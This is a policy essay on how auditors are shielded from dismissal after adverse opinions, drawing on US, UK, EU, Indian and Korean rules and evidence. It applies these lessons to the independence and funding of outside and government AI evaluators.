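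The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* requires the notice a company files when its auditor leaves to say whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and when. The notice must also say whether the board or one of its committees approved the decision, and whether the auditor qualified or modified its opinion in the last two years, which includes adding a going-concern warning. A company that dismisses its auditor after such a warning must therefore disclose the warning again.

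The notice must also describe any disagreement with the auditor during the last two financial years and up to the day the auditor left. A disagreement is a difference of opinion about accounting, disclosure or the conduct of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the company had not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction. Resolved disagreements count, as do those the auditor raised only in conversation. The disagreement must involve the people responsible for the accounts and for the audit report, and early differences that disappeared once both sides had the facts do not count.

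The company must disclose some of the auditor's warnings even if nobody argued about them. These "reportable events" include warnings that the company's internal controls were too weak to produce reliable accounts, or that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers said. According to SEC staff guidance (2011), the company must report a weakness in its controls even if it has since fixed it. A company that had no disagreements must say so, but one that had no reportable events doesn't have to mention them. A company can therefore hide a reportable event by leaving it out, whereas it would have to make a false statement to hide a disagreement.

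The auditor can reply to the notice. The company must show the notice to the auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, what it disputes. The company must then publish the letter. The SEC's *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), a version of the rule for small companies, gave the auditor ten business days to write the letter. If the auditor refuses, the company should disclose that, according to SEC guidance (2008).

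Two other duties make it harder to shop for an opinion in secret. Under the 2007 version, a company that had asked its new auditor in advance what kind of opinion it might give had to disclose this if the answer was an important factor in an accounting or reporting decision. It also had to describe the new auditor's views and say whether it had consulted the old one. The second duty, as Debevoise explains, applies when a disputed item still affects the accounts and the new auditor accepts what the old one rejected. The annual report must then show what the accounts would have looked like under the old auditor's approach. This comparison is more useful for disputes about figures than for going-concern warnings, which often leave the figures unchanged.

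### How much the notices reveal

The SEC manual's list does not include the company's reason for dismissing its auditor. Only 163 of the 828 companies in Lennox's sample gave a reason. Suffolk Bancorp denied that its disagreement with Grant Thornton had caused the dismissal, and outsiders had little way to check this.

The auditor's letter does not fill this gap, because it responds to what the company has written. Suppose a company reports only that it dismissed its auditor on 3 March and that they had no disagreements of the kind the rule covers. The auditor can agree with the whole report even if it suspects that the company dismissed it as punishment for a warning.

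In *Opaque Auditor Dismissal Disclosures*, Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens used about 1,400 dismissals to test how informative the notices are. Roddel (2021) reports in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* that companies that disclosed disagreements or other auditor concerns were not more likely to restate their accounts later. The disclosures also did not help predict which companies would lose their stock exchange listing, according to the abstract quoted by Marsh in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*.

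The date of the dismissal was a better guide to later restatements. Dismissing an auditor in the second half of the financial year, or during the audit work after it ended, raised the chance of a restatement by roughly 40%. For example, if 10% of companies would otherwise restate, about 14% would after a late dismissal. Companies usually engage their auditor early in the year, so those that dismiss it late have changed their minds within months. Burks and Stevens think growing disputes explain the pattern, yet companies were no more likely to disclose a dispute when they dismissed their auditor late.

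Kim and colleagues found a worse pattern, in which riskier groups of companies disclosed fewer adverse events. Companies that changed auditors during the annual audit disclosed the fewest, followed by those that changed in the fourth quarter and then those that changed earlier in the year.

Disclosed disputes may predict so little because companies hide other disputes, or because companies that report disputes candidly are also more careful with their accounts and correct errors before publication. Such care would weaken the link between disclosed disputes and later restatements even if every disclosure were accurate, but it doesn't explain why the riskiest companies disclose least.

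A company may have a financial reason to be vague about why it dismissed its auditor. Suppose a company worth $100 million expects its shares to fall by 1% after a vague notice and by 4% after one that describes a serious dispute. Describing the dispute would cost shareholders an extra $3 million. If the company hid the dispute and the truth came out later, it would lose a further $10 million, so hiding it pays unless the chance of discovery is above 30%. The auditor's letter should raise that chance, but only if the auditor is willing to contradict the company in public.

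Direct questions may work better. In 2010, the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about its expertise, lacked the work ethic it wanted, and had given it a main contact who was still a student. It also said it had kept the auditor longer than it wished because a filing deadline was close. This is only the company's account, but it contains far more than most notices do. Burks suggested that the SEC routinely ask such questions when it reviews companies' filings, since it already publishes that correspondence.

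### What investors make of a dismissal

Disclosure deters dismissals only if someone reacts to it. Investors seem to react, though more to the timing of the change than to what the disclosure says. Kim and colleagues found that share returns around an auditor change were worse when the change came during the audit than when it came earlier. Her and colleagues found that investors saw abrupt changes as riskier than planned ones.

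Having to justify a dismissal should discourage a company from removing an auditor who is about to issue a warning, but it offers less protection once the warning is out. A company punishing its auditor for a report would probably act between the report and the shareholders' meeting, when the change would count as planned. The notice would mention the warning, but investors would already have read it, and the date would look routine.

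The shares may also fall because investors have learned that the company is in more trouble than they thought, rather than because they are punishing retaliation. The reason makes little difference to the auditor, so long as managers expect the fall and hesitate to dismiss them.

### The UK auditor's statement

In the United States, the auditor comments on the company's account of events, while in the UK it must write its own. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor of a public interest company (a listed company, bank or insurer) must state the reasons for its departure, whatever the cause. The statement must include anything connected with the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know, and an auditor that fails to send one commits a criminal offence.

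The company has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, unless it asks a court to stop this. The auditor sends copies to the audit regulator and, if the company does not go to court, to the public register of companies. When an auditor leaves before its term ends, the company usually has to give the regulator its own version of the reasons, so the regulator can compare the two.

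UK auditors also have a right to address the shareholders. Managers cannot dismiss an auditor mid-term without a majority vote at a shareholders' meeting. The auditor sees the proposal in advance, can write a response that the company must circulate, and can speak at the meeting. An auditor who resigns can usually make the directors call a meeting to hear why, and directors who ignore the request commit an offence.

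A court can suppress the auditor's response or statement if it finds that the auditor is seeking "needless publicity for defamatory matter". It can then order the auditor to pay some or all of the company's costs, even if the auditor took no part in the case. An auditor who has already lost the client might well write a bland statement to avoid that risk.

Most auditors seem to prefer uninformative resignation statements. *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that Sir Donald Brydon's independent review of UK auditing found that the vast majority of these statements contained little of substance and reached shareholders too late. In 2021 the government agreed that the rules were failing to give shareholders and the regulator meaningful information.

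The government raised auditors' fear of legal liability as a possible concern, but ICAEW said its discussions with auditors suggested otherwise. Commercial caution could also be part of the explanation. Cowle and Rowe's US evidence suggested that companies avoid audit offices with a reputation for strictness, and an auditor who publicly criticises a former client may put off future clients.

Brydon wanted auditors who resign, or who decline to bid again, to answer five set questions. These ask whether the auditor left because of a disagreement with the audit committee, information the company withheld, managers who would not cooperate, weak company processes that made the audit cost more than the fee allowed for, or a breakdown of trust. Set questions have much the same advantage as the fixed wording of a going-concern opinion, since the auditor has to say yes or no. ICAEW objected that auditors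 might need legal advice before answering, which would delay the statement. The Act still had no such questions in November 2024.

### Dismissal only for cause

EU law requires more than disclosure. Article 38 of Directive 2006/43/EC allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on "proper grounds", which exclude differences of opinion about accounting treatments or audit procedures. The current text, published by EUR-Lex (2026), also excludes disagreements about sustainability reporting. *Appointment and Dismissal*, an earlier version of the same chapter, also requires both the company and the auditor to explain any dismissal or mid-term resignation to the audit regulator.

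The rule does not force companies to keep incompetent auditors. At listed companies, banks and insurers, the regulator or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or capital can ask a court to remove the auditor on proper grounds.

Article 38 does not mention a right for a dismissed auditor to sue for its position back. An auditor dismissed without proper grounds therefore depends largely on the regulator or on rights under national law. Regulators can fine the company, name it publicly, ban a member of its management for up to three years, or order it to stop breaking the rules.

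It is harder to establish whether regulators use these powers to protect critical auditors. National regulators must publish their final sanctions and keep them online for at least five years, so each country should have a public record of enforcement. They also report totals to a European committee, but those totals don't have to separate wrongful dismissals from badly performed audits. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a small number of sanctions could mean either that companies obey the rule or that they successfully hide their real reasons for dismissing auditors.

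A company can easily hide its real reason for dismissing an auditor. It can tell the regulator that the audit cost too much, that the service was slow, or that it had lost confidence in the audit team. Some of these complaints will be true, and a regulator would have to show that the company would have kept the auditor had they not disagreed.

The UK adopted the rule when it was an EU member, but left a large loophole. A court that hears a request to remove an auditor may not treat a difference of opinion as proper grounds, but the Act lets shareholders vote to remove an auditor at any time without giving grounds. Section 994 of the Act treats a removal over a difference of opinion as unfair to some of the shareholders, which allows a shareholder, but not the auditor, to take the company to court.

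### Moving the decision to independent directors

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, federal law did not specify who had to choose a US company's auditor, and managers often made the choice. Section 301 of the Act gave that decision at listed companies to an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors.

The idea is that these directors have less to fear from an adverse judgment than the managers whose work the auditor judges. They have no salary or bonus from the company to protect, and shareholders may blame them if they dismiss an auditor who turns out to have been right.

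Managers still have a role in the process. Debevoise notes that some auditors' contracts are still addressed to and signed by the chief executive and finance chief, with the committee receiving copies. Managers also work with the auditor every week and can tell the committee that the auditor is slow or difficult. A committee that relies on their account could dismiss a critical auditor in good faith.

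### Carcello and Neal

Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal produced the best-known evidence on whether independent committees protect auditors. They used data from before Sarbanes-Oxley, when audit committees varied much more. Some included many affiliated directors, who had ties to the company or its management beyond their board seats.

Carcello and Neal (2000), in *Audit Committee Composition and Auditor Reporting*, studied companies in financial distress during 1994. The larger the share of affiliated directors on the audit committee, the less likely the auditor was to issue a going-concern opinion.

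In *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, Carcello and Neal (2003) studied new going-concern warnings issued by the six largest audit firms between 1988 and 1999. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor when the audit committee was more independent, when its members had more expertise in governance, and when they owned fewer of the company's shares. The link between independence and protection from dismissal grew stronger over the period.

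The result on shares makes sense because a going-concern opinion can reduce the value of a director's own shares. Even a director who is independent of management may therefore have a personal reason to resent the opinion.

Other findings suggest that an audit committee's independence matters more than its technical skill. *Audit committee effectiveness* (Neal, 1998) found that companies with more independent committees changed auditors less often after a going-concern opinion. Members' accounting knowledge and the time they had for committee work made no detectable difference.

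Carcello and Neal's two main studies each cover something the other would miss. Suppose there are 200 distressed companies, half with independent committees and half with affiliated ones, and auditors in each half believe 40 warnings are due. With independent committees, auditors issue 36 warnings, and four of those who warn lose their clients. With affiliated committees, they issue only 20, and six do. A study of dismissals would show the risk after a warning rising from 11% to 30%, but not the 16 additional warnings that auditors withheld. A study of opinions would show the missing warnings, but not the dismissals that could explain them.

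Carcello and Neal reached a similar conclusion from real data. They argued that when affiliated directors dominate the audit committee, managers can often press the auditor to leave out a warning, and can dismiss an auditor who refuses.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the threat of removal deters adverse judgments, but companies were not assigned their committees at random. Affiliated directors may include bankers or business partners who could help rescue a struggling company, which might give its auditor good reason not to issue a warning. Managers who fill a committee with friends may also differ in other ways, such as choosing a lenient auditor. The 2000 study could not easily separate that selection effect from the effect of the threat of removal.

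Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit Committee Independence and Disclosure*, found that distressed companies with more affiliated directors on the audit committee also discussed their own survival more optimistically, both in the notes to the accounts and in management's commentary. Perhaps these companies had better prospects, or nobody on their committees restrained the managers.

### The committee members' own seats

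Independent directors can lose their positions too. In the 2003 study of dismissals, independent members of the audit committee left their posts at a significantly higher rate after the company dismissed its auditor.

Managers may have pushed out directors who defended the auditor. If so, the rule has partly moved the threat of removal from the auditor to the people who are supposed to protect it. Or the directors may have resigned in protest, or to protect their reputations as the company got into deeper trouble. In that case, dismissing the auditor also loses the company some of its independent directors, which might make managers more reluctant to do it.

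The result covers only committees whose company dismissed the auditor. To find out whether defending an auditor puts directors' seats at risk, researchers would also need to follow directors who defended one successfully. If those directors kept their seats, the turnover figures would overstate the risk.

### Evidence after the reform

A later study, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, found no significant link between audit committee characteristics and auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions. It also found no link between the committee's accounting expertise and dismissals after those opinions, and contrasted its results with research from before Sarbanes-Oxley.

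The reform could explain the difference. Once the law requires every member to be independent, committees differ much less in independence, so a statistical comparison is unlikely to detect its effect even if it still protects auditors. Hoitash and Hoitash's finding of fewer dismissals after unfavourable opinions fits this explanation, although other parts of the reform could also have reduced dismissals.

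Companies may also have met the legal definition of independence without changing much, since a director can have no financial ties to a company and still be an old friend of its chief executive. In *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Need for Audit Committee Independence*, Cardwell, Sennetti and Poulson (2011) asked whether committees that look independent support an auditor's going-concern opinion, and reported contrary evidence from the textile industry, though one industry is a narrow test.

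### Ways round the rules

A company that wants to punish its auditor can give vague reasons for the dismissal, persuade the auditor to resign, or wait until the auditor's term ends. The rules address some of these tactics better than others.

| Rule | Vague reasons | Resignation by agreement | Waiting for the term to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notice | Company need not give a reason | Company must still file a notice | Company must still file a notice |
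| UK statement | Auditor must give reasons, but often says little | Auditor must normally still give reasons, and can usually demand a meeting | Auditor of a public interest company must still give reasons; others need not |
| EU proper grounds | Company can cite cost or service | Company needs no grounds, but both sides must explain to the regulator | Rule does not apply |
| Independent audit committee | Members can question managers and the auditor in private | Members can ask the auditor why it is leaving | Committee also decides on renewal |

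Burks and Stevens describe auditor resignations in the United States as a clear sign of accounting problems or a risky audit, and dismissals as ambiguous. A company therefore has more reason to label a resignation a dismissal than the reverse, and companies do report the vast majority of auditor changes as dismissals.

The most serious weakness of the EU rule is that a company can wait for the auditor's term to end and then not renew it, and a first appointment can last only one year. In the earlier examples, the client is worth $758,000 to the auditor over five years. With yearly terms, a ban on mid-term dismissal secures only the current year's profit, about $182,000. If a warning makes the client 20 percentage points less likely to renew, the auditor still expects to lose about $115,000 by being honest. Softening the warning is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 5.8%, compared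 with 7.6% without the rule. The ban would protect the auditor much better with a long guaranteed term, like Italy's nine years.

UK law deals better with companies that wait until the end of an auditor's term to replace it. Such a company must normally let the outgoing auditor write to the shareholders. The duties to notify the regulator are weaker at unlisted companies, where they apply only if the auditor leaves early, according to *Auditors’ cessation/resignation statement*, guidance from the accountancy body ACCA.

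The disclosure and proper-grounds rules don't cover a threat that succeeds. If the auditor drops its warning to keep the client, the company has no dismissal to announce or justify. An audit committee can do more, because it oversees the auditor all year and can step in while the company and the auditor are still arguing. It is also the only one of these protections that a study (Carcello and Neal, 2000) has linked to more warnings rather than only to fewer dismissals.

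Similar rules for AI evaluators would need to cover more than the end of a contract, because a developer can cut an evaluator's access without ending the contract. The evaluator would also need the right to publish its own account despite any confidentiality agreement.

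## What happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor?

Rotation, disclosure rules and independent audit committees all leave the choice of auditor with the company. A more radical protection is to have someone else choose and pay the auditor. Researchers tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, with auditors who measure factories' pollution rather than examine their accounts.

### The Gujarat experiment

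In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered the most polluting kinds of plant to have an environmental audit every year. Most of these plants hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules already included some familiar protections. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors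 evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009, at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever it reported.
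3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare how truthful the auditors were under each system.

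Under the old system, the auditors were often untruthful. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Auditors also reported 73% of their particulate readings as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

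About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings get less weight.

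The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits might have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them.

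### Which part of the package worked?

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence so far that changing an auditor's incentives changes what the auditor reports. Companies in the earlier studies chose their own auditors, but the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random. It also included a second measurement of the same pollution, whereas studies of going-concern opinions can only check whether the company later failed.

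Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. On average, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing lenient auditors with strict ones. A further comparison, which also subtracted the pollution the engineers had measured, gave a result in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

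The experiment cannot show which part of the package made auditors more honest, because the researchers had too few plants to test each part separately and introduced the first three together. Their other evidence on the separate parts is weaker because it did not come from random assignment.

| Part of the package | How it could help | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditor | The plant can't dismiss an auditor over a bad report | None |
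| Fixed central payment | The fee covers the work and doesn't depend on the result | None |
| Re-measurement | False readings are more likely to come to light | After a surprise check, firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system |
| Pay for accuracy | Honesty earns money | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when this began |

Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Auditors received 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but taking the measurements properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more. An auditor interested only in money would have kept the extra fee and continued inventing readings, unless it feared the checks.

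The checks alone might also have failed. Duflo and colleagues point out that if plants had still hired their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would have kept bringing in business. In terms of the earlier condition for when softening is worthwhile, assignment reduced what an auditor could lose by being honest, and the checks raised the chance that leniency would be exposed.

Auditors under the new system could still fear removal, but for the opposite reason, because the power to drop them had passed from the plants to people who wanted accurate readings. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, but auditors may have expected to lose their place in the scheme if their readings were consistently too low.

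Pollution is also easier to check than most of what overseers judge, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. An auditor's opinion on whether a company's rescue plan is convincing can't be checked this way, and it could be wrong without being dishonest. The researchers warned that the benefits might fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

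### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has applied the idea to company accounts, on a much larger scale but without a randomly chosen comparison group. It adopted the system as a last resort after a run of accounting frauds, mainly in industries such as shipbuilding and construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Requiring companies to change auditors every six years had not stopped the frauds.

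Under the "6+3" scheme, part of a wider audit reform in 2018, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the regulator then assigns one for three. The regulator can also assign an auditor for a specific reason, such as the company's weak finances. It scores audit firms on their size and quality control, and matches the highest-scoring firms with the largest companies. Each assignment lowers the audit firm's score, which spreads assignments across firms.

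The evidence on audit quality is mixed. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes research on companies due to receive an assigned auditor. Discretionary accruals, the easily adjusted part of their profit, fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before assignment. Audit adjustments, corrections auditors ask for before a company publishes its accounts, also tended to increase that year. Of the Korean evidence, this increase comes closest to showing that auditors objected more often.

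The improvement came before the assigned auditors arrived. Companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor was therefore enough, and that the regulator didn't need to choose it. They may be right, since any rotation gives an outgoing auditor reasons to be stricter. But the outgoing auditors also knew that the client would not choose their successor. A company that picks the new auditor itself can pick one that will overlook old errors, so ordinary rotation might have had less effect on the outgoing auditor. The wider reform also set standard audit hours from 2019, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to either cause.

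The same research found no evidence of better audits where the regulator had assigned an auditor because of a company's weak finances. This is discouraging because these companies are the most likely to need a going-concern opinion. The assigned auditors may have been no more willing to object than others, or they may not yet have known the companies well enough to find many problems.

The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to a companies' association survey reported in Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden*. Some of the increase paid for longer audits, but hourly rates also rose, by nearly 40% at the four largest audit firms and by 23.5% at the rest. Companies accused assigned auditors of exploiting their position. A company that cannot dismiss its auditor has little power to bargain with it, which is one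 reason the Gujarat researchers set the fee in advance.

The regulator surveyed 156 companies with newly assigned auditors. The companies complained of high fees, demanding audits and arguments between the old and new auditors, and saw little improvement in quality. Foreign investment banks, pension funds and credit rating agencies were more positive, as Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies* reports. The companies' complaints are not necessarily a bad sign, because a new auditor who never disagreed with the old one would add little. But the companies had to pay for the audits, while investors got any benefit without paying.

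Assignment protects the auditor for only three years in every nine. According to Herald Business, large accounting firms have been undercutting one another's fees to win major clients since 2023, when companies began choosing their own auditors again after their assigned periods. This looks like the low-balling in DeAngelo's theory, and auditors hired this way may be especially reluctant to upset the client.

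The system remained in force in 2026. The government had considered nine years of free choice instead of six, or two years of assignment instead of three, but kept the original terms. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* reports that the regulator sent 1,230 companies advance notices of auditor assignment for the 2026 financial year, 506 under the periodic scheme and 724 for specific reasons.

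The government has also been extending the system. Asia Business Daily's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* describes a February 2026 plan to assign auditors to unlisted companies with assets of at least 500 billion won if they have suffered embezzlement or changed their largest shareholder three times in three years. In July, the government published a draft rule that would let medium-sized audit firms with good records audit large listed companies, which would give the regulator more firms to choose from.

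### A shared fund for AI evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund that would choose and pay outside evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. The paper estimates this at about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels.

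An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum standards for evaluators, and rotate those who work with a single developer. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

With the fund, an evaluator would lose less money by angering one developer. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a contract with one developer. If a harsh report ends the contract, the evaluator loses all $2 million. Now suppose five developers each put $20 million a year into a fund, which pays the evaluator the same $2 million. If the criticised developer leaves and the fund cuts all its payments in proportion, the evaluator loses $400,000. The developer would also have to leave publicly, which is harder to pass off as a routine decision than letting a contract lapse.

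However, the fund's managers would have a new reason to be cautious, because the developer's departure would cost them $20 million, far more than any one evaluator had at stake before. They might avoid conflict with the developer by giving sensitive work to lenient evaluators, which would be a selection effect.

Contributions that are binding for several years would reduce this risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* similarly treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, but treats free credits from an AI or cloud company as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them.

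Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This might be the quickest way to start, but it would give the developers influence over the fund's early rules and the standards for who counts as an independent evaluator. A rule that sounds reasonable, such as requiring a long record of similar work, could exclude a critic as effectively as dismissing them.

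Under the proposal, auditors would be chosen and paid centrally, as in Gujarat, but there would be no routine re-measurement or bonus for accuracy. The proposal mentions the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks each piece of work, but doesn't explain how this would be done. The researchers believed that the parts of the Gujarat package depended on one another. If so, a fund without regular checks would probably bring a smaller benefit.

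### Could a regulator assign AI evaluators?

A regulator could keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one to each developer, as South Korea does with auditors. This would stop a developer from replacing a harsh evaluator with a lenient one, as long as the regulator did not give in to the developer's complaints.

The main difficulty with assigning AI evaluators at random is that there may be too few of them for it to make much difference. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, and more volunteered for the new system than it needed. An AI regulator might have only two or three organisations able to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and one of them might already work for the developer. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a complex AI developer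 would.

A second evaluator could check some kinds of work by repeating it. If the first reports that a model cannot complete a set of hacking tasks, the second can rerun a random fifth of them with the same model and tools. This would expose invented or careless results. It would be less useful for checking whether the tasks were hard enough or the safeguards strong enough, which are the judgments an evaluator could most easily soften.

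Paying for accuracy would be riskier. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings were a reasonable stand-in for the truth, but with AI, a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might discourage the first from reporting a danger that others had missed.

Assigning an auditor also achieves nothing if the developer refuses to cooperate. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that filed no audit risked closure, about 30% of plants filed none in a typical year. The researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. AI developers control access to their models more tightly than factories control access to their chimneys. A fund or regulator that cannot require access might assign evaluators only to the developers with the least to hide.

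### Evaluators who work for the government

Governments can also employ evaluators themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so no developer can dismiss its staff or stop paying them. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Developers could still withhold their models, since their cooperation with the US centre began as a voluntary agreement under President Biden.

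A publicly funded examiner can still be underfunded. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer that asks for a stronger examiner may sincerely want one, or may prefer a single federal body to many less predictable critics.

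The government also gains the power to remove the evaluator. It may want good news about an industry it promotes, or want to keep bad news from its rivals. In 2026, the US centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings.

The first director to go was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Representative Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that it had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the department, which thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction. It said it chose his replacement, Chris Fall, before Burns had finished joining.

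Burns had hardly had time to make an adverse judgment as director, so the department can't have been punishing him for one. If Khanna's explanation is right, the department removed him because of where he had worked. That could still affect other evaluators, because many people qualified to test advanced AI have worked for a developer, and they would learn that they could lose the job over the wrong connection.

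Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. His resignation is weak evidence of political pressure, since officials also leave for ordinary reasons. The head of the centre's parent institute then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

The reported halt in publication matters more than either departure. In June, Senator Budd (2026) asked two senior White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. An evaluator under such an order can reach any conclusion without fear, but the public won't hear about it. None of the protections for individual evaluators would help, because nobody has to be dismissed.

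The government may have had security reasons for the order. A detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker, and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) presented the order as part of a wider debate about security and innovation. Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The order was therefore probably not meant only to protect American developers from embarrassment.

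But secrecy also makes it harder to notice if officials start softening the findings. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House was not releasing its framework for evaluating advanced AI. Outsiders would then know neither the results nor the standard the evaluators applied.

By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. Their concern doesn't show that anyone at the centre had changed a finding.

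To protect its evaluators from its own interference, a government could give their director a fixed term, allow removal only for misconduct or incompetence, and require the centre to publish at least a summary of every assessment. A legislature could also set the budget several years ahead. These measures would still work only if the government were willing to follow its own rules.

Evaluators in several countries would be harder to silence, because no single government could remove them all, but they would need to be able to test the models themselves. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, in each of the three published joint exercises by government AI institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed test tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. If the leading institutes had dropped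 an awkward result, Kenya's institute might have been unable to reproduce it.

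## How exposed are outside AI evaluators?

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no regulator to assign them work and no central fund to pay for it. Like company auditors, they depend on the goodwill of the companies they judge. The threat of removal is stronger for AI evaluators than for auditors in some ways and weaker in others.

### Few developers, and often no fee

A large audit firm has thousands of clients, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI, and some of them rarely use outside evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with evaluators, that Google DeepMind used them but published less about it, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent.

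The threat of removal is stronger because evaluators have so few clients. Rules for accountants typically treat a client as a danger to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator that earned the same from every developer would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI evaluators might need a higher limit, though evaluators could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

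Some evaluators avoid the problem of fees by not charging any. Following its standard policy, METR took no payment for its 2026 investigation at OpenAI, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It did accept free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

An evaluator can depend financially on a developer that pays it nothing, because its donors may be funding work that requires the developer's cooperation. Most studies of auditors measure dependence by fees, and by that measure METR's dependence on OpenAI would be zero. Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year, all from donors, to test unreleased models from three developers. If one developer withdraws and the donors cut their grants by a third to match, the evaluator loses $2 million a year.

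Donors might instead give more to an evaluator that lost access for being honest, which would weaken the threat. Auditors have no such supporters. Evaluators can't count on this help, though. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient.

Developers can also make access worse without ending it. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators already struggle with very low rate limits, updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that substitute weaker versions of a model without notice. Any of these may be an ordinary technical problem, so an evaluator could hardly prove that a developer had caused it deliberately.

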